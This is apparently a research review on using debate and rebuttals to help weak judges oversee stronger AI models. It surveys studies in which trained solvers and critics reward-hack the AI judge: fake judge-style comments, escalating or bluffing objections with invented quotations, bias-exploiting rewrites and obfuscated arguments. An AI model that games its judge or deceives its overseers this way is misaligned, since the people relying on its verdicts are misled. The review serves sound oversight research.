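*When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a test much closer to conference review. An AI referee criticized papers and then received confident rebuttals that contradicted its criticisms without offering new evidence. The average rating rose by 0.53 points. Scores went up for 81% of the papers and down for none. At ICLR 2025, by comparison, the average rating rose for about half of the papers, and many of those papers' authors had run new experiments or revised the text.

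An AI reviewer that behaves like this has almost no defense against an empty rebuttal. To judge how well it distinguishes sound rebuttals from empty ones, we would also need to know how much its scores rise after a sound one. Some of its original criticisms may also have been mistaken, in which case the higher score was right even though the rebuttal was empty.

*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) presents RebuttalAgent, a system that helps authors write persuasive rebuttals. It profiles the reviewer's stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, plans a strategy, and then writes a reply using passages from the paper. The researchers trained it first on 70,000 examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many drafts and learns to write more like the ones that receive a high reward. The reward came largely from the model's own grades for its drafts, on criteria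 such as persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence.

An automated grader gave RebuttalAgent's replies 9.42 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.96 for its base model. Experienced reviewers who didn't know which system had written each reply gave RebuttalAgent 9.57, GPT-4.1 8.99, and a model trained to imitate real authors 6.75. Without the reviewer profile, the automated grade for persuasiveness fell from about 8.9 to 8.3, so tailoring the reply to its reader seems to help.

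The graders scored attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness. Persuasiveness included the strength of the evidence, but nobody recorded whether the original criticism was valid or whether the reply answered it correctly. The researchers also left out criticisms that called for new experiments, so that the system wouldn't learn to invent results. This was a sensible precaution, but it means RebuttalAgent specializes in disputes that an author can try to win without new experiments.

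Other systems use different signs of a good rebuttal. The planner in *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) learned from rebuttals after which reviewers raised their scores. At ICLR, the initial scores predicted a rise better than the text of the reply did, so many of those rebuttals may have succeeded because of which reviewers they got rather than how good they were. However, the planner also checks how well the paper supports each possible line of argument and discards those that score too low.

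By contrast, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and rebuttals but left out the final ratings, because a rating given after the discussion often no longer matches the first review. They rewarded their rebuttal-writing model for resembling the real authors' replies, keeping to the required format, and citing papers it had found in a search. The citation reward should catch invented references, but not a real paper cited for something it doesn't show. As in GoodPoint, the training uses the paper authors' own view as the standard.

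*Defend* (2026) comes closest to measuring correctness. It adds reference rebuttals and labels for the reviewers' errors to a set of reviews, then uses an AI judge to rate generated replies for factual correctness and strength of refutation. A little guidance from the reviewed paper's author improved both. Looking up relevant literature made replies more factually correct but no stronger as refutations.

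*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, describes the main challenge as ensuring that rebuttals rest on evidence, stay faithful to the paper and lead to actual revisions, rather than merely persuade. No published study seems to measure both whether an AI-written rebuttal is correct and how much it changes a reviewer's score.

### Speaking last and arguing from belief

The judge in a debate hears both sides, but the side that speaks last may still have an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their opinions several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that all four answered consistently. The models then debated in pairs, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the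 judge.

In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument. In sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument, but the first speaker couldn't answer the second's final argument. The second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in every pairing of models except OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 was a much stronger debater. The researchers couldn't always swap which side each model argued in sequential debates, so an easier position may account for some of the advantage.

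Before some debates, the researchers described the judge to a debater as someone likely to disagree with the debater's own opinion, then let the debater choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would supposedly favor, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. RebuttalAgent is designed to profile its reader, and these models did something similar without being trained to.

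Choosing the judge's side may not have been the debaters' best strategy, because all four models won more often when they argued for what they had originally believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge had absorbed much the same moral opinions as the debaters in training, so a debater arguing from belief was usually arguing for what the judge already thought. The judge was actually instructed to be objective, but it picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whoever was arguing.

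However, when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Arguments can therefore score well on the kinds of criteria used to grade RebuttalAgent and still lose debates. Because the questions had no right answers, this experiment cannot show whether the ratings or the debate results are closer to the truth.

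### When a critic makes the judge more accurate

Developers often train AI systems on tasks where no program can check the answer, and use another model's verdict as the reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes those verdicts more accurate, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model read it and said whether it agreed. The two then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model labeled the solution right or wrong.

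The judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote. In the consultancy version, the solver defended its solution alone and never had to argue for an answer it hadn't chosen. This makes it a tougher comparison than a setup in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The critic was free to agree, so it was less of an advocate than the debaters in most earlier studies.

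The table shows the change in macro-F1, the measure used in the ACL 2018 study, averaged here over right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
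| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a model for a wrong answer teaches it to repeat that answer. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap in the programming tests, so the benefit did not come from extra computing power alone.

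Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarize the critic's objection as testimony. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added a mathematics test and described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

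Further argument made almost no difference to the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. Rebuttals had little to correct in these debates, so this result doesn't show that they are worthless to an AI judge. The critics rarely invented flaws. Their mistakes were mostly in accepting bad solutions, and a solver has no reason to correct a critic who does that.

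### What happens when debaters train against the judge

Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Training makes the judge's weaknesses more dangerous because a model learns to do more of whatever earns reward, including anything that fools the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that, without an opponent, training can make a model's answers more convincing to an AI judge without making them more accurate. Qwen3 models answered school mathematics questions with their reasoning suppressed and were trained on the judge's verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%, so by the end at least 74% of answers were wrong but accepted. A panel that required models from three different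 families to agree still accepted 55% of the manufactured errors.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training can work better with an opponent. They trained debaters to answer reading comprehension questions by quoting from a story that the judge couldn't see, and the judge became more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much more capable model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions and also acted as the critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of times the judge accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1-r$. The researchers used the true answers only to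 monitor the training.

They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects, then

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A judge that always returns the same verdict scores low, as it would on macro-F1.

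Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability and the solver's own accuracy fell. The solver had learned to add comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver maintained its peak accuracy.

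Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider lasting accuracy more important than the peak, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. But accuracy may have lasted partly because the solver learned more slowly. For debate, they cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so it had less opportunity to find tricks in the same number of steps.

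The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting objections to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such restrictions, training by debate will by default teach the players to exploit the judge. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions but learned to object anyway, because they were rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution.

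When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic came to rely on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. The reply didn't help the normal judge. This fits Elasky and colleagues' result, since a rebuttal is most useful when a critic makes false objections that the judge can't detect alone. The solver's replies had problems too, growing more emphatic and accusatory as training went on.

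In *Research update: RL on debate games*, by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), the critic prevailed over the judge more completely. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy on mathematics problems rose further with debate than with consultancy. But when the critic had a second turn after the solver's reply, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge also yielded to the critic, but more slowly.

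The solver kept improving even with a judge this bad, probably because a right answer was still slightly more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, which is enough for training to favor right answers. These results come from a single training run per setting, and Wells and colleagues describe them as signs of life. They blame the judge's poor performance on the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains when a solution is rejected and also speaks last.

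Kenton and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that the debaters in the other experiment had nearly mastered its easy problems before training. That would leave a critic with few real mistakes to find. Still, the two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also dominated the debates until they limited the length of its arguments.

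Studies disagree more clearly on whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, solutions selected this way won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic's turn removed the problem, but selecting critiques the same way brought only small, statistically insignificant further gains. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, by contrast, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. Picking the best of a few samples can't produce behavior that the original model would almost never show, so it may miss both the skills and tricks that a critic learns in full training.

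Changing the rules of debate doesn't reliably prevent exploitation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on prover–estimator debate, a variant meant to stop debaters from winning with arguments too convoluted for a judge to evaluate. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

Training a critic to argue for the correct verdict may not solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic on fixed solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when trained on that task. But it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

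## Which findings carry over from peer review to AI debate

A finding about reviewers should carry over to debate if its cause is also present there. ICLR scores drifted upwards partly because authors argue only for higher scores. In a debate, someone argues the other side, so there is little reason to expect the same drift. Reviewers also tended not to raise scores after vague replies. Debate judges will see vague replies too, so this resistance probably carries over.

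The last column of the table gives the likely mistake if someone used rebuttals to predict how well debate judges would do.

| Feature | Conference rebuttal | AI debate | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Nobody has the job of answering the authors' reply | A second AI system answers | Too pessimistic, because false claims in rebuttals often go unanswered |
| Known answer | None | Known in experiments, unknown in real use | Either direction, because nobody knows which score changes were corrections |
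| Judge's stake | Reputation among colleagues, no reward for being right | Usually anonymous, sometimes a small bonus for being right | Probably too pessimistic, because reviewers have reasons to defend a first score |
| Judge's expertise | Works in or near the field | Often chosen for not knowing the subject | Too optimistic, because experts spot more bad arguments |
| Time | A few hours on the paper, then little time for the reply | Often minutes, in one sitting | Either direction, because reviewers prepare more but may read the reply in a hurry |
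| Number of judges | Three or four, who read one another's reviews | Usually one | Overstates the advocate's influence, because reviewers also move one another |
| New evidence | New experiments and, at ICLR, a revised paper | Often only arguments about fixed facts | Too optimistic, because some higher scores reward a better paper |
| Optimization | One reply, with no practice on those reviewers | Training can try thousands of arguments on the same judge | Too optimistic, because training finds the judge's weak points |

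Nobody can add up these errors because researchers have measured few of them. The best evidence concerns the effect of having an opponent. In the technology debates, judges who heard opposing debaters abandoned far fewer right answers than judges who heard a lone consultant. Rates from peer review therefore carry over badly. For example, 23% of ICLR 2025 scores rose, but we can't use that figure to estimate how often a debate judge would change an answer.

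Some rows also depend on the kind of debate. Debaters who quote from a text that the judge can't see bring new evidence, much as authors do in rebuttals, so rebuttals are a somewhat better guide to that kind of debate.

### What optimization does to a judge's flaws

The largest difference is optimization, which here means trying many arguments and keeping or learning from the ones that win. Suppose 5% of the arguments an advocate could make exploit some flaw in the judge, such as a habit of trusting technical language. An advocate who picks one argument at random finds a flaw 5% of the time. One who tries 50 independent arguments and keeps the best finds at least one that works with probability

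$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The judge is equally gullible in both cases. A test with randomly chosen arguments would show a 5% failure rate and would not reveal the 92% rate.

The calculation assumes that the arguments are independent, that the advocate can tell which ones work, and that an argument that exploits a flaw always wins. If the 50 arguments are variations on five ideas, the figure falls to about 23%. If the advocate gets no feedback and has to guess which argument is best, it falls back to 5%. Authors are close to that last case because, although they know what people in their field tend to like, they send one reply to reviewers they have never practiced on.

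A debater in training gets the judge's verdict on every attempt. Kenton and colleagues note that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, and the solver that Zhou trained improved only at convincing the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety research done by AI agents. It warns that optimization will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these mistakes may not resemble human ones. If so, experience reviewing human authors would prepare reviewers poorly for catching them.

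An equally able opponent can expose the trick. If it does so 80% of the time and the judge accepts the explanation, 1% of arguments still work, and an advocate with 50 tries has about a 40% chance of finding one. To bring that chance back down to 5%, the opponent would have to expose about 98% of the tricks.

The opponent can also search for tricks. If it tries 50 attacks on a true answer, it has the same 92% chance of finding one that fools the judge. Both sides would then have a winning trick in about 85% of debates, and the verdict would depend on how the judge responds when both are used. Proponents of debate hope the honest side has the advantage in those cases, but showing that it does would take evidence about how judges respond, not just this arithmetic.

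Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested a mild version of this selection. They generated AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, rely on logical fallacies, or anchor the judge on an early claim. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate. The researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the rewritten side and none switched away, and otherwise regenerated it.

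Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The four styles had effects of 7 to 11 points, and none was significant alone.

This shows that tricks selected on AI judges can work on people, but it is a weak test of whether an opponent can counter them. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the rewritten version. A live opponent might have pointed out the trick. The 88 people who correctly identified the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. They may just have been more careful readers, but we would expect such a gap if exposing a trick weakens it.

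### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent can't expose a flaw that it can't find. In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the case where the opponent can't locate the error, which it calls the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater shows that it has factors with a fast test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, and splits this claim into two parts, that there are no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that one part must be false but can't say which without factoring the number, which is far too hard. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that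 it is impossible to say which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. The dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It defends that claim with another one, and so on, until it is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

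Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If a 1,000-step argument has one false step, a judge who checks 100 steps finds it 10% of the time. Conference records can't show how common such arguments are in rebuttals, because a flaw that nobody found doesn't affect the scores.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by giving the opponent an easier job. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can check. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is larger.

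Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Because Alice can't find the false one, she will almost certainly pick a true one. Bob's estimate for that subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

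Bob's easier job makes Alice's harder, because he can undermine a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest Alice therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, then the conclusion must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes})\le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Here $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument has $q$ parts and fails when any one of them fails, $\rho$ rises to $q$, and the method loses its advantage over checking every step. It therefore suits questions with many overlapping pieces of evidence better than long proofs.

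The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. An honest prover's guaranteed average payoff over $d+1$ levels of argument is only $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. With $\rho=4$ and four levels, that is 1/256 of the largest possible reward unit, which may be a faint signal to learn from. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

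Guan and Hou tried and failed to train small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate this way. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover barely changed during training. They say this doesn't refute the theory. Their models didn't learn to play even without deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test the method on the problem it is meant to solve.

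### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Even in prover-estimator debate, a human gives the final answer, and that answer may be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that debate training had made a system safe. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the human input is good.

A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could still be wrong in almost every debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the questions they normally receive. Debaters influence which questions reach the judge, so they could learn to steer nearly every debate toward questions in that share.

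One proposal would let Bob overrule the judge on any questions he chooses, as long as these make up no more than $\epsilon$ of ordinary questions. Alice then wins only if her argument would survive errors in any set of that size. One reader objected that all the judgments relevant to a narrow question might fit within $\epsilon$, so Bob could overturn them all and defeat a true claim. Another asked how anyone could measure $\epsilon$ where there are no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could supply better answers for some questions, but this would help only where better human judgment is available.

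Another response is to use several judges. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also stress that a jury should be evaluated on the worst claims a debater can steer it towards, since its average performance may hide them.

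The 50-argument example shows why diversity among judges matters. If three judges each fall for an independent 5% of arguments, only 0.7% of arguments fool a majority. An advocate with 50 tries then succeeds about 30% of the time instead of 92%. With seven such judges, the advocate would need about 13,000 tries to reach a 92% chance of success. But if the judges all share the same flaw, a jury of any size is as easy to fool as one judge, and AI judges trained on similar data may be close to this. Also, 13,000 tries is a lot for an author but not for a model in training, so even a jury with fully independent flaws only makes an argument that fools the majority harder to find.

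### Recording a judgment before the arguments

Researchers can't tell a judge's corrections from new mistakes without knowing the judge's first answer. This is true by definition, so it needs no experiment. But a judge who has committed to an answer may then defend it.

The evidence for that worry is mostly by analogy. The animated-chart trial found no clear anchoring among reviewers, but it could have missed a moderate effect. People who were confidently wrong about COVID-19 were harder to correct, but their confidence may have been the cause, whether or not it was recorded. No debate study described here randomly varied whether judges committed to an answer first. A study could easily test this by asking a random half of the judges for an initial answer. Those answers would still show how accurate judges were at the start, and comparing the two halves' final answers would show whether committing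 did any harm.

### Keeping judges apart until they have voted

The evidence for this choice comes from experiments, mostly with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of one model to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). These panels ended up less accurate than panels that voted or discussed freely. Discussion after a debate did not help human judges, whose best results came from confidence-weighted voting.

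Discussion did help in one case, where seven-judge panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). These judges also had different invented personalities, so the cause is unclear, and the researchers didn't test voting with mixed panels. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any of the rules.

When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one sometimes found an incorrect proof that the other had missed. Judges in an AI debate can't share such findings if they only vote, which is a reason to let them talk at some point. They could vote, share specific factual claims, and then vote again, with both votes recorded. Who speaks first may matter less, since it made no clear difference in the ICML 2020 trial.

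### Showing both sides together

Experiments support showing judges both cases together, but only as a way to protect right answers. Doing so made AI judges, and the people studied by Recchia and colleagues, less likely to change their answers but at most slightly better at recognizing when they should.

One side still has to come first on the page. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side opened and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may explain this large gap, but so may the stories themselves, because each of the four always had the same opening side and two may have been harder. Swapping the order for half the judges would separate the two explanations, and takes little effort when both sides write simultaneously.

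### Requiring an answer to every disputed point

The case for applying findings about evasion in rebuttals to AI debate rests largely on analogy. Authors can leave out criticisms they can't answer, and Barnes and Christiano saw similar evasion from dishonest debaters. In response, they had each side list its claims and objections. One disputed claim then went to the next round, and the last round decided the debate. They developed this rule through practice and didn't compare it with a control group. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a stricter rule, under which the judge treats an unanswered argument as conceded. The questions debated had no known answers, so the results couldn't show whether the rule improved verdicts.

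Studies of judges' mistakes suggest the gain might be small. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest side had left a judge's question unanswered in only 5% of the cases that human judges got wrong. It had chosen poor quotations in 67%, and the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges had missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the human debates they got wrong.

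AI judges have the same problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles and traced 11 to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw. Answers don't help if the judge fails to use them, so making the judge respond to each disputed point may be more useful. The detective study offers tentative support for this. People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but nobody had assigned them to use that approach.

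Requiring debaters to answer every objection could also reward them for raising as many as possible, since a one-sentence objection can take a page to answer. Kenton and colleagues used a narrower rule that avoids this problem. They told the judge to reject a solution if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the solver might have invented the citation.

### Testing judges on questions with known answers

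This finding has the most direct experimental support, because almost everything known about discernment in debate comes from such tests. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking, before relying on a critic, whether it classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies what it says. So far, the only evidence for this check comes from their five pairings of models.

A judge can pass such a test for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have relied on their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy scores well on questions people can answer, but it would fail on the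 questions where oversight is most needed.

As the 50-argument example shows, the choice of arguments matters as much as the choice of questions. A useful test would therefore take its arguments from debaters trained against the judge being tested, and would be repeated with new questions as training continues. Conferences could run a similar test by inserting known errors into test papers, but reviewers would have to spend hours on papers that nobody intends to publish.
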